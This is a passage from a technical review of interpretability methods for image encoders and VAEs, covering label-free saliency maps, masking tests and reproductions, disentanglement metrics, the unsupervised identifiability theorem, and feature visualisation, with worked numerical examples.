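The representation of the original, $f(x)$, stays fixed, so $g_x$ changes only when the copy does. Any linear saliency method can then explain $g_x$ as if it were a class score:

$$b_i(f, x) = a_i(g_x, x),$$

where $a_i$ is the score that the method gives to pixel $i$ and $b_i$ is the resulting label-free score.

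Because the method is linear, the result equals the sum of the maps for every latent unit, each multiplied by that unit's value for the photograph. But the program has to run the method only once, even for 2,048 units. The weighting is modelled on classifiers, where one could blend the maps for all the classes in proportion to their probabilities. The values of latent units aren't probabilities, but Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that weighting by them still makes sense, because in most networks a unit at zero is inactive and a very active unit should count for more.

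Take an encoder with two pixels and two latent units. The first unit adds the pixels together and the second copies the second pixel, so the encoder is a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The image (2, 1) has the representation (3, 1), and therefore

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = 3(\tilde{x}_1 + \tilde{x}_2) + 1 \cdot \tilde{x}_2 = 3\tilde{x}_1 + 4\tilde{x}_2.$$

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies each slope by the pixel's value, which gives scores of 3 × 2 = 6 and 4 × 1 = 4. They add up to 10, which is also the squared length of the representation, 3² + 1². For any method that is both linear and complete,

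$$\sum_i b_i(f, x) = \|f(x)\|^2 - b_0.$$

This is completeness applied to $g_x$, since $g_x(x)$ is the squared length. The constant $b_0$ depends on the method. For Integrated Gradients, it is the value of $g_x$ at the baseline picture, which is zero in the example. The plain gradient is not complete. It gives the map (3, 4), so it ranks the second pixel first, while Integrated Gradients ranks it last. The impossibility theorems for linear and complete methods apply to $g_x$ as they do to a class score.

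### What the inner product and the baseline assume

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that rotating or reflecting the latent space leaves the map unchanged, because neither operation affects inner products. Stretching one axis changes the inner products and can therefore change the map, even though a decoder can undo the stretch. Doubling the second latent unit for every image changes the representation in the example to (3, 2) and the pixel scores to 6 and 7, which reverses their order.

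Moving the origin can matter even more. Subtracting 3 from the first unit for every image turns the representation into (0, 1). The first unit then has no weight, and the pixel scores become 0 and 1, but nearest-neighbour rankings don't change. The argument that zero means inactive works for a ResNet, whose outputs can't be negative, but not for the MNIST encoder, because zero has no special meaning in its linear output.

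Some kinds of training barely constrain the inner product. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, trains an encoder by predicting the representation of one part of a picture from that of another, without reconstructing pixels. *Social-JEPA* (2026) explains that if the prediction error is zero, it stays zero under any invertible linear transformation of the latent space, provided the predictor changes to match. Such a transformation can change inner products by stretching or skewing the space, so two equally good encoders can give different saliency maps for the same photograph.

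The inner product also does not measure changes perpendicular to the representation. If a pixel contributes (1, −3) to a representation of (3, 1), its score is 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0, although deleting it would move the representation by about 3.16.

The baseline represents the absence of information. Crabbé and van der Schaar use a black picture for MNIST and a heavily blurred copy of the image for CIFAR-10. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients can't mark the gap at the top of a four that distinguishes it from a nine, because black pixels always score zero. With a blurred baseline, an area of even colour barely differs from its blurred version and scores close to zero, even if the encoder depends heavily on colour. In the two-pixel example, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the scores from 6 and 4 to 3 and 0.

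### The masking test

To check that high-scoring pixels matter to the encoder, Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the $M$ highest-scoring pixels with those of the baseline picture $\bar{x}$ and measure how far the representation moves:

$$\left\| f(x) - f\left(m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \bar{x}\right) \right\|.$$

The mask $m$ is 0 at the replaced pixels and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. They ran the test on the denoising encoder for MNIST and the SimCLR encoder for CIFAR-10. In both cases the shift grew quickly over the first few pixels and then more slowly, and was much larger than when they masked random pixels. Integrated Gradients did best, although it had some advantage because the test used the same baseline as the map.

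Both reproductions that report this test in detail confirmed the MNIST result, but neither fully reproduced the CIFAR-10 result. Langezaal and colleagues got curves of a different shape on CIFAR-10, though Integrated Gradients and Gradient Shap still outperformed random pixels. Gradient Shap, a relative of Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient at random, slightly noisy points between the baseline and the picture. Pariza and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage over random pixels on CIFAR-10, but they did find it with an autoencoder for Tiny ImageNet. The suspected cause, as with the CIFAR-10 rankings, is different random starting weights.

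The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks, because random pixels are a weak comparison. Most of an MNIST picture is black, and replacing a black pixel with black does nothing, so most randomly chosen masks have no effect. Any method that selects ink will do better, whether or not it depends on the encoder. In Pariza and colleagues' measurements on a VAE for MNIST, the average shift was 2.84 with the top 10% of pixels masked, 15.96 with 20%, and 28.35 with 50%, 80% or 100%, presumably because no ink was left after the first half. Masking random pixels within the digit, or the brightest pixels first, would be a fairer comparison.

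The results also depend on which values replace the original pixels. When Pariza and colleagues used values based on the inverted brightness of each pixel instead of black, none of the original trends held. They concluded that replacement values should not depend on the picture, a condition that the blurred baseline for CIFAR-10 does not meet.

The masking test also has the basic weakness of erasure tests, which is that the altered pictures are unlike those in the training set. The denoising encoder was trained on whole digits with random noise added, never on digits with their main strokes blacked out. If an encoder were trained to fill in missing pixels, its output might shift less even if its map were equally good.

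Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with classifiers in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They compared ordinary training with contrastive training that uses labels to give pictures of the same class similar representations. They added a linear classifier to the contrastive encoder so that Grad-CAM had a class score to explain. When they removed pixels in order of importance on CIFAR-10, the area under the curve was 0.27 for the contrastive network and 0.37 for the ordinary one, where lower is better. They caution that the ordinary network's maps may be no less faithful, because contrastive networks may give more reliable outputs on damaged pictures, which would make the test more accurate for those networks.

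Masking can also fail as a test of saliency maps because the network is too robust to it. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) used a common score that measures how the importance of masked regions correlates with the change in a classifier's output. The average scores for 118 combinations of model and saliency method all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while the typical spread between images was 0.23. Masking an important region barely changed the output of these networks, so the score couldn't separate good maps from bad ones.

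Crabbé and van der Schaar also removed the top-scoring pixels from MNIST and trained a new autoencoder on the damaged pictures. Its test loss rose more than it did when they removed random pixels. Because the new encoder was trained on the same kind of pictures it was tested on, masked images were not unfamiliar to it. However, the result shows only that the removed pixels contain information useful for the task, which the original encoder may not have used. The comparison with random pixels also has the same weakness as before.

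### Four pretext tasks on MNIST

With one map per image, researchers can compare encoders whose latent units have nothing in common. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained four encoders of the same design on MNIST, each with four latent units. Three came from autoencoders. The first autoencoder rebuilt the original digit, the second removed noise, and the third did *inpainting*, filling in the 20% of pixels deleted at random during training. The fourth encoder was a classifier trained with labels, with its final layer removed.

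For each pair of encoders, they computed the Pearson correlation between the Gradient Shap scores over all test images and pixels. They did the same for example rankings, using one over the distance in the latent space as the score of each of 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 test images. Langezaal and colleagues repeated the comparison of maps with Integrated Gradients. All figures are averages over five runs:

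| Pair of tasks | Maps, Gradient Shap | Maps, Integrated Gradients | Example rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and denoising | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Reconstruction and inpainting | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Denoising and inpainting | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Reconstruction and classification | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Denoising and classification | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Inpainting and classification | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

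The reproductions closely match the original Gradient Shap and ranking figures. Pariza and colleagues got 0.32 to 0.44 for the maps and 0.06 to 0.13 for the rankings, while Langezaal and colleagues got 0.30 to 0.45 and 0.07 to 0.17.

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that different pretext tasks don't produce interchangeable representations. Their figures also suggest this. The denoising encoder's maps tend to mark small connected patches, while the classifier's maps tend to mark isolated pixels. For one ambiguous digit, only the classifier's top-ranked training image had the right class. The reconstruction encoder's map gave little weight to the loop at the bottom of that digit, which may explain why its top-ranked image was a poor match.

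They also conclude that the classifier's maps are not distinctive, since they correlate with the autoencoders' maps about as well as the autoencoders' maps do with one another. This depends on the saliency method. With Integrated Gradients, all three pairs of autoencoders score higher than any pair that includes the classifier, although the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The classifier's rankings do differ more from the autoencoders' in the original figures, but the gap nearly disappears in Pariza and colleagues' reproduction, where the rankings for reconstruction correlate at 0.09 with those for both denoising and classification.

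The table doesn't show that the encoders agree more about pixels than about related images, because the two kinds of correlation aren't comparable. Both saliency methods give every black pixel a score of zero, so any two maps agree perfectly on the background. If a fifth of the pixels contain ink and two maps give those pixels unrelated positive scores, with a standard deviation equal to their average, the correlation over the whole picture is 0.44, as high as any Gradient Shap figure in the table.

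An extra experiment by Langezaal and colleagues makes this worry more serious. They added a stacked capsule autoencoder, a very different design that describes a digit by its parts and their positions. Its Gradient Shap maps still correlated at 0.37 to 0.43 with those of the other four encoders. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that their own correlations are about as strong as those typically found between the places where two people look in a picture, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from the shape of the digit. Computing the correlation over ink pixels only would help separate that effect.

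The figures for the rankings, 0.06 to 0.12, could instead greatly understate how similar the two encoders' rankings are. They are correlations of inverse distances, and the inverse distance is enormous for a training image very close to the test image, so a few such images can dominate the result. For example, one encoder might place five training images at distances of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 from the test image, and another might swap the first two distances and agree on the rest. The rank correlation would be 0.9, but the Pearson correlation of the inverse distances would be −0.23.

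### Differences between runs of the same task

The comparison also lacks a control for random initialisation. Two denoising encoders that start from different random weights will give somewhat different maps and rankings, but neither the original study nor the reproductions report how much these differ. If the maps from two such encoders also correlated at about 0.4, the pretext task would explain little or nothing of the disagreement in the table.

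The standard deviations for the original maps are at most 0.02, which means that the correlation between, say, a denoising and an inpainting encoder is about the same every time. This doesn't show whether two encoders for the same task would agree any better.

Maps are likely to differ greatly between training runs. Stretching or shifting the latent space changes them, and autoencoder training barely restricts either. Random starting weights may explain the CIFAR-10 discrepancies, and the original authors told Langezaal and colleagues that VAEs are extremely unstable from run to run. Arrighi and colleagues cite research showing that models trained on the same data very often learn different features, so they chose not to judge maps by their agreement across models.

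The missing control, a comparison between encoders trained on the same task, should need almost no extra computation. If every run trained new encoders, there are already five for each task, which gives ten same-task pairs for each task to correlate. The difference can be attributed to the task only if those pairs agree clearly better than pairs from different tasks. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that these encoders have different maps and rankings, but not why.

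### Contrastive and joint-embedding encoders

Explaining an image's similarity to itself has limits that more careful training runs can't remove. In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) object that it doesn't specify what the image should be contrasted with. A pixel may score highly because it distinguishes a dog from a cat, or because it distinguishes the dog from meaningless noise. They instead choose a set of reference images and a set of contrasting images, and explain the image's average cosine similarity to the first set minus its average cosine similarity to the second. A user could then look for the pixels that make a picture resemble dogs rather than cats.

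They tested this by starting from a blurred picture, restoring the highest-scoring pixels first, and measuring the probability that a linear classifier assigned to the reference images' class. With Integrated Gradients on a SimCLR encoder for ImageNet, the average probability was 0.422 for the new method and 0.362 for similarity to the image itself. On CIFAR-10, with another self-supervised encoder, the new method scored lower, at 0.386 against 0.403. The new method would be expected to do better on this test, because its target already contains information about the class.

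Cosine similarity suits contrastive encoders because they are trained with it, but its plain gradient is zero at every pixel when a picture is compared with itself, because the cosine is then at its maximum of 1. Nishankar and colleagues compare the photograph with its mirror image instead. Their method, HiLRP, is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for newer vision transformers, and it treats the lengths of the two representations as constants. It therefore explains Crabbé and van der Schaar's inner product divided by a constant, with the mirror image's representation held fixed. HiLRP can also explain how well a photograph matches a caption in CLIP.

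Nishankar and colleagues applied HiLRP to 30 images using six public vision transformers that shared an architecture but differed in their pretraining. They conclude that the training objective, rather than the architecture, determines what the maps mark, but the experiment can't rule out an effect of architecture because it didn't vary it. Public models can also differ in their training data and length of training, and this comparison, like the MNIST one, lacks the control of several training runs for each objective. HiLRP's scores are also only approximately complete, adding up to between 13% and 77% of the output on five vision transformers trained as classifiers.

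*Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) computes its maps from the squared length of the vector produced by the small extra network that follows the encoder during training. At the photograph itself, the gradient of the squared length is exactly twice that of the inner product, so both give the same Grad-CAM map apart from scale. For a photograph of a tabby cat with a laptop, one version of the encoder produced a map covering much of the background, and the most similar images it retrieved tended to show laptops. When the researchers cropped the laptop out, the maps of all the encoders concentrated on the cat and the retrieved images were of cats. The agreement between the maps, the retrieved images and the effect of cropping is better evidence than a map alone, though it comes from very few examples.

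Another approach is to measure how far particular edits move the representation, without making a map. In *CI-JEPA*, Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026) trained a JEPA on photographs of flowers, with the added task of predicting how its representation would change after an edit. Covering the centre of the flower moved the representation by 4.42 on average, compared with 3.48 for tinting the background and 2.83 for blurring it. We would expect this order if the encoder depends more on the flower than on its surroundings. But Dutta and colleagues warn that the edits differ in area and strength and may leave artefacts, any of which could produce the same order. Covering an equally large patch of background would be a simple check.

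## Reading the latent units of a variational autoencoder

A VAE has a decoder, so researchers can inspect a latent unit without a saliency map, by changing the unit's value and looking at the decoded picture. This is called a *latent traversal*. A program encodes a picture and takes the means $\mu_j$ as the picture's representation. It then sets one unit to −3, −2 and so on up to 3, keeps the others fixed, decodes each version and lays the results in a row. This range covers nearly all the values that a standard normal distribution produces. If the shape grows along the row and nothing else changes, researchers name the unit "size".

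A traversal changes a latent unit and records the effect on the decoder's output, so it shows accurately how the decoder uses that unit but reveals less about the encoder. It also follows a single line through the latent space, so the result can depend on the starting point. Suppose the decoder draws a shape $z_1 \times z_2$ pixels to the right of the centre. If the starting picture has $z_1 = 0$, changing $z_2$ does nothing and the unit looks dead. If it has $z_1 = 2$, the same change moves the shape.

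Some latent units are dead. *How do Variational Autoencoders Learn?* (Bonheme and Grzes, 2022) describes how VAEs reduce superfluous units to noise, while the remaining units become very precise.

### Training units that people can name

Nothing in an ordinary autoencoder stops a unit from changing a shape's size, position and rotation all at once. Higgins and colleagues hoped that raising β in the VAE loss would prevent this. The extra weight falls on the whole divergence, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the divergence contains a more specific term. Averaged over the dataset, it splits into three parts:

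$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)\right) = I(x; z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z) \,\Big\|\, \prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z_j) \,\|\, p(z_j)\right).$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of representations across all the images. $I(x; z)$ is the information that a representation carries about its image. The middle term, the *total correlation*, is zero only if the units are statistically independent. The sum at the end measures how far each unit's own distribution is from a standard normal.

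β-VAE penalises all of this more heavily, including the information about the image, which is why its reconstructions lose detail. Chen, Li and colleagues' model, the TC-VAE, multiplies only the total correlation by β. At β = 1 both models have the same loss as an ordinary VAE.

### Scoring units against known factors

Because dSprites records the true factors of every picture, researchers can use it to test the encoder as well as the decoder. Higgins and colleagues score the encoder using pairs of pictures that share one factor, such as size, and vary at random in everything else. They average the absolute differences between the paired representations and train a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from these averages. If one unit encodes only size, its average difference is zero when the pairs share size, which makes the factor easy to identify.

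The score can be too high. Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022) point out in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* that the classifier may reach 100% when all the factors but one have their own units, presumably because it can identify the last factor by elimination. The FactorVAE score replaces the classifier with a simpler rule that finds the unit that varies least when a factor is fixed and takes a majority vote on which factor that unit stands for.

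Chen, Li and colleagues proposed the *mutual information gap*, or MIG. For each factor $v_k$ it compares the two units that carry the most information about it:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{(1)}; v_k) - I(z_{(2)}; v_k)}{H(v_k)},$$

where $H(v_k)$ is the factor's entropy, the most information that any unit could carry about it. The three shapes in dSprites are equally common, so the entropy of shape is log 3, or 1.10 nats. If the best unit carries 0.9 nats about shape and the runner-up 0.2, the gap is 0.64. If two units share the information equally, it is zero. However, MIG doesn't directly penalise a unit that also carries information about a second factor. Another score, Modularity, measures exactly that, so the two can disagree about the same model.

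### Why unlabelled images cannot fix the axes

Computing any of these scores requires knowing the true factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, without further assumptions, no method can find the right units from unlabelled images alone.

The core of the argument is easiest to see in a picture of a white bar on a black line. Let $z_1$ be how much the bar's half-width differs from the average and $z_2$ how far its centre lies from the middle of the picture, and suppose both are independent and standard normal. Now define two other quantities:

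$$u_1 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 + z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This is a rotation of the latent space by 45 degrees. The density of a standard normal distribution depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation preserves, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and standard normal. A decoder for the new units can rotate them back and then draw the bar as before. Both models therefore produce the same pictures with the same frequencies.

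But the units mean different things. Apart from a constant factor, $u_1$ is the position of the bar's left end and $u_2$ is the position of its right end. Moving or widening the bar changes both. If the true factors are position and size, the rotated model is completely entangled, and nobody could discover this from unlabelled pictures, however many they had. Someone interested in the positions of the ends would call the same model perfectly disentangled.

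The theorem covers any distribution with at least two independent units, even if a rotation would change the distribution. In that case, one can transform each unit so that it has a normal distribution, rotate the units, and then reverse the transformation. This gives infinitely many equivalent models in which every new unit depends on every old one almost everywhere.

Even so, traversals of real VAEs often show units that people can name. Holtz and colleagues credit earlier work with finding a reason, which is that the usual encoder adds independent noise to each unit. The total divergence therefore depends on which axes the units follow. Suppose a good reconstruction needs a noise level of at most 0.1 for the bar's position but only 0.5 for its size. When a unit's values are standard normal over the dataset, its average divergence is $\log(1/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is its noise level.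 Separate units for position and size then have a total divergence of log 10 + log 2, or about 3.0 nats. With the rotated units, both need a noise level of 0.1 to keep the position accurate, and the total rises to 4.6 nats.

The VAE loss is therefore lowest for the axes that transmit a picture with the least information. Here, those axes are position and size because the two need different precision. If they needed the same precision, axes that mix position and size would require just as much information, and chance would determine which set the model learned.

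### More than 12,000 models

To find out how often training gets this right, Locatello and colleagues compared six methods, including β-VAE and TC-VAE, on seven datasets. They used six strengths of regularisation for each method and trained every combination from 50 random starts. All the networks had the same architecture and ten latent units.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in a model's disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. In many cases, the seed made enough difference for a model with a bad setting to outscore one with a good setting. A published traversal from a model with easily interpreted units is therefore weak evidence about the method, since the same code with a different seed might have produced units that nobody could name.

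Without the true factors, nobody could reliably pick out the lucky runs. Neither the reconstruction error nor the divergence tracked the disentanglement scores consistently. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing a setting by its best score in one place and using it elsewhere. They recorded how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model:

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
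|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Except for Modularity, the scores mostly ranked the models similarly, though how similarly varied between datasets. A longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), is more critical of the scores and reports systematic differences between them.

Stronger regularisation made the randomly drawn values $z_j$ less correlated, as intended, but generally made the means $\mu_j$, which most people inspect, more correlated. Dead units may be part of the reason. If a dead unit's mean is a hundredth of another unit's for every image, the two means correlate perfectly, but noise hides this correlation in the drawn values.

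Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer labels. They compared a classifier's accuracy after training on 100 labelled representations with its accuracy after 10,000, and found no reliable advantage for models with higher disentanglement scores.

### Ways around the theorem

The theorem covers only learning from separate images with no further information. Locatello and colleagues suggested using grouped pictures, videos, or experiments in which a system acts on its surroundings. In the bar example, pairs of pictures that differ only in position could help. Within each pair, one unit changes in a model with separate units for position and size, but two change in the rotated model, so the pairs can be used to distinguish the two models. The pairs don't need labels giving the factor's name or value. Successive video frames could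 serve the same purpose if the bar moves without changing its width.

A few labels can also remove the need for aligned units. In 2025, Sonthalia and colleagues drew an age axis between two photographs of faces. This is a labelled direction, and it doesn't have to coincide with any unit. New losses for disentangling VAEs were still appearing in 2026. They can change which axes training favours, but the theorem implies that whether those axes are the right ones depends on the data.

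Another approach compares models trained from different random starts. If training has settled on particular axes, these models should resemble one another, whereas entangled models can each mix the factors differently. Holtz and colleagues train several copies of each design, record how the decoder's activations develop, and prefer designs whose copies develop alike. On dSprites, their ranking correlated at 0.54 with Higgins and colleagues' score and 0.60 with MIG when they used five copies of each design, and at 0.61 and 0.69 when they used 25.

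That is useful for choosing β, but the method ranks designs by the average over their copies, so it does not identify the lucky run. Copies can also agree on the wrong axes. If axes that nobody would name give a lower VAE loss, every copy may find them.

The kind of agreement between models also matters. Bonheme and Grzes trained 300 VAEs and found, using measures that ignore rotations, that the encoders' layers learned very similar representations whatever the loss and its strength, except for the layers that output the means and spreads. By these measures, the two models of the bar are identical. Deep k-nearest neighbours, SimplEx and the label-free saliency map also ignore rotations, so none of them can detect whether an encoder's units are disentangled.

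### A saliency map for every unit

The label-free map sums the maps of all the latent units. Crabbé and van der Schaar asked whether this loses useful information when a model has been trained to give each unit its own meaning, so they computed a separate Gradient Shap map for each unit's mean, with a black baseline. They did this in β-VAEs and TC-VAEs at β = 1, 5 and 10, with three latent units for MNIST and six for dSprites.

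If such maps could identify a unit's role, different units should ideally mark different parts of a picture. Crabbé and van der Schaar measured how similar the units' maps were by averaging the Pearson correlation over all pairs of units. For each dataset, they then examined the model with the lowest average, since its maps were the most likely to distinguish the units. The maps were still hard to interpret. One MNIST unit responded to a digit but not to a similar one. A dSprites unit marked the inside of a square in one picture and only its edges in another, and several units often marked the same place.

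A higher β also did not consistently make the units' maps more distinct. As β rose, the correlation between units fell slightly on MNIST (Spearman correlation with β of −0.15) but rose on dSprites (0.43).

Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the dSprites result by the fact that different factors can depend on the same pixels. Both the position and the scale of a shape can be read from its edges. The white bar makes this exact. Brightening the pixel just beyond either end makes the bar one pixel longer, which changes the four possible units as follows:

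| Unit | Pixel beyond the left end | Pixel beyond the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the centre | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Width | +1 | +1 |
| Position of the left end | −1 | 0 |
| Position of the right end | 0 | +1 |

The maps for the position and width units mark the same two pixels, while the maps for the units that encode the two ends have no pixel in common. Choosing the model with the least overlap would mean picking the entangled one, so separate maps are a poor test of disentanglement. A map that shows only which pixels affect a unit cannot distinguish position from width, but a map with signs can, because it shows that the two ends shift the centre in opposite directions.

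The signs of the correlations can make their average misleading, however. A unit that encodes position may increase to the left or to the right, and the choice is arbitrary. If the maps of three units all correlate with one another at 0.6, reversing one unit and adjusting the decoder to compensate leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it changes two of the three correlations to −0.6 and the average to −0.2. Crabbé and van der Schaar's formula for the correlation keeps the signs, so an average near zero may mean either that the maps are unrelated or that strong positive and negative correlations cancel.

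They also measured how the importance of each pixel, ignoring its sign, is divided among the units. If $p_j$ is unit $j$'s share, the entropy $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ is zero when one unit has all the importance and largest when all units have equal shares. The entropy fell as β rose, with Spearman correlations of −0.56 on MNIST and −0.76 on dSprites, but stayed fairly close to its maximum. Dead units could produce this fall without any specialisation. The entropy is 1.79 with six equally sensitive units, and 1.61 if one is dead and the other five remain equally sensitive. Crabbé and van der Schaar noticed a nearly inactive unit in their dSprites model.

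### Five runs or twenty

The reproductions confirm that a higher β doesn't reliably separate the maps, but the details differ. Langezaal and colleagues report that their box plots of the correlations look quite unlike the originals. The original authors put this down to the instability of VAEs between runs. Langezaal and colleagues' averages over five runs were as follows:

| β | β-VAE, MNIST | TC-VAE, MNIST | β-VAE, dSprites | TC-VAE, dSprites |
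|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.304 | 0.267 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.238 | 0.283 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.370 | 0.403 |

If the code follows the published formulas, the two kinds of model have the same loss at β = 1, so the 0.037 difference between their dSprites averages in that row gives a rough idea of the noise. The MNIST figures show no clear trend. On dSprites the correlation ends higher than it started for both models, but for the β-VAE it first falls by as much as it eventually rises.

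Crabbé and van der Schaar report training 20 models for each combination of model type and β, or 120 per dataset, but Langezaal and colleagues found that the published code trains only five, or 30 per dataset. The slight fall on MNIST could easily be noise with either number of models. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.15 about one time in ten with 120 models, and about four times in ten with 30. The rise on dSprites is much harder to explain as noise, since a correlation of 0.43 would almost never arise by chance with 120 models, and only about one time in fifty with 30.

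The sources also give different latent sizes. The original uses three units for MNIST and six for dSprites, but Langezaal and colleagues report the reverse. This is probably a slip in their text, because they ran the original code, whose documented layers match the original sizes, and Pariza and colleagues also used three units for MNIST. If Langezaal and colleagues did swap the sizes, the two sets of box plots would not be comparable.

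To make the maps easier to read, Pariza and colleagues then added a training penalty on differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth maps. With this penalty, the correlation between units on MNIST fell clearly as β rose. For an eight, one unit marked mainly the centre and top, and another the bottom. They conclude that the units' roles are no longer hard to identify. But MNIST has no record of true factors to check this against, and, as with the two ends of the bar, units can depend on separate parts of an image without representing anything a person would name.

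### Attention maps and anomalies

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, had already made maps for individual units with a different method. They compute a Grad-CAM map from the encoder's last convolutional layer, with a latent unit in place of the class score. Grad-CAM's final ReLU is reasonable for a class score but awkward for a latent unit, because the unit's sign is arbitrary. If the weighted sum of the feature maps is 2 in one place and −3 in another, the map marks only the first place. Flipping the unit's sign would make the map mark only the second.

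Liu and colleagues used the maps in training by penalising overlap between two units' maps. Adding this penalty to FactorVAE, another model that penalises total correlation, raised the best disentanglement score on dSprites from about 0.82 to 0.90. This seems to contradict the example of the bar, but both figures are best scores, and Locatello and colleagues' experiment shows how much the random start alone can change such scores. A comparison of averages over many runs would be more convincing.

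Their main application is finding defects. They train a VAE on normal pictures only, add up the means of all the latent units for a test picture, and compute the map of that sum. In a model trained on handwritten 1s, the map of a 7 highlights the top bar. On video of a pedestrian walkway, where cars and bicycles count as anomalies, the maps reached an area under the curve of up to 0.92 for separating anomalous pixels from normal ones, compared with 0.86 for the difference between the picture and its reconstruction.

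They also tested the method on MVTec-AD, a collection of 5,354 photographs of objects and textures, some with defects. It scored 0.90 on cables, against 0.86 for the best of four existing methods, and did slightly better than them on hazelnuts. It did much worse on capsules (0.74 against 0.94) and tiles (0.80 against 0.93).

A map can also have a high area under the curve but mark small defects inaccurately. On screws, the area under the curve was 0.97, but even at the best threshold the marked region and the true defect shared only 17% of their combined area.

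These results show that the maps can help locate defects in some kinds of picture, but not that they explain the latent units. The sum of the means is an odd measure of abnormality, since a picture with means of 3 and −3 is far from normal but scores zero. And a defect may activate the convolutional layer simply because it looks unusual, regardless of what the latent units do with it.

*Constrained unsupervised anomaly segmentation* (2022) tested this by comparing Grad-CAM maps of a VAE with maps of the same layer's activations, which use no gradients. The correlation was 0.98, and the gradients seemed to do little more than rescale the map. If the same holds for Liu and colleagues' models, their maps mostly show where the convolutional layer is active. Randomising the layers between the feature maps and the latent units would test this, since a map that explains a unit should change when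 those layers do.

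## Synthetic images that maximise a unit's response

A latent traversal needs a decoder, which classifiers and contrastive encoders lack. Feature visualisation needs only the network that contains the unit. A program keeps the weights fixed and changes the starting noise step by step, following the gradient of the response $s$ with respect to the pixels:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla_x s(x_t),$$

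where $\eta$ is the step size.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, described the method that most later work builds on. The target can be a unit at one position, a whole feature map or a class score. They got better pictures by maximising the class score than by maximising its softmax probability, possibly because the probability also rises when other classes' scores fall. If two classes both score 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering one score to −1 raises the other class's probability to 0.95, even though nothing belonging to that class has been added to the picture.

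### What the constraints add to the picture

Without further constraints, the program produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that the unit responds to strongly. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why these patterns form, but they think layers that skip positions are part of the cause. Suppose a layer moves a filter three pixels wide along a row, two pixels at a time, and every weight is 1. The filter covers every other pixel twice, so the gradient along the row alternates between 1 and 2. Following this gradient produces stripes, or a checkerboard in two dimensions, regardless of what the unit responds to in photographs.

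These patterns are closely related to *adversarial examples*, pictures with small changes that people barely notice but that greatly alter a network's output. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use the same procedure to visualise units and to generate adversarial examples. Researchers have to restrict the picture to get something recognisable, and every restriction adds something that did not come from the network.

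A smoothness penalty, for instance, discourages differences between neighbouring pixels. Take a unit that responds to $x_1 - x_2$, the difference between two neighbouring pixels, and ignores the next pixel, $x_3$. With pixel values between 0 and 1, its response is largest for a sharp edge, where $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. With the penalty, the program might instead maximise

$$(x_1 - x_2) - 2\left[(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_2 - x_3)^2\right].$$

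The best difference is now only 0.25, and $x_3$ equals $x_2$. The picture shows a faint edge next to an even patch, but the unit responds more strongly to sharp edges, and its response doesn't depend on the patch.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the most probable picture under a distribution proportional to $\exp(s(x) - \lambda R(x))$, where $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ its strength. The penalty therefore acts as an assumption about which pictures are likely.

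Random shifts also suppress fine patterns. Before each step, the program moves the picture by a few pixels, so only patterns that raise the unit's response at many positions can build up. Moving one-pixel stripes by one pixel swaps light and dark, so the next step undoes the gain from the last. But if a unit responds to a single bright pixel at one exact position, shifts of up to two pixels either way spread that pixel into a bright bar five pixels long.

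Olah and colleagues also describe the picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies instead of a grid of pixels. They scale the waves so that a step of a given size changes broad areas more than fine detail, as in natural photographs. For a picture of two pixels, such a description might use the average brightness $a$ and a detail number $b$ that counts for a tenth as much:

$$x_1 = a + 0.1b, \qquad x_2 = a - 0.1b.$$

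If a unit responds only to pixel $x_1$, an ordinary gradient step brightens $x_1$ alone. In the new description, the gradient is 1 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, so a step along it raises $x_1$ by 1.01 and $x_2$ by 0.99, even though the unit ignores pixel $x_2$.

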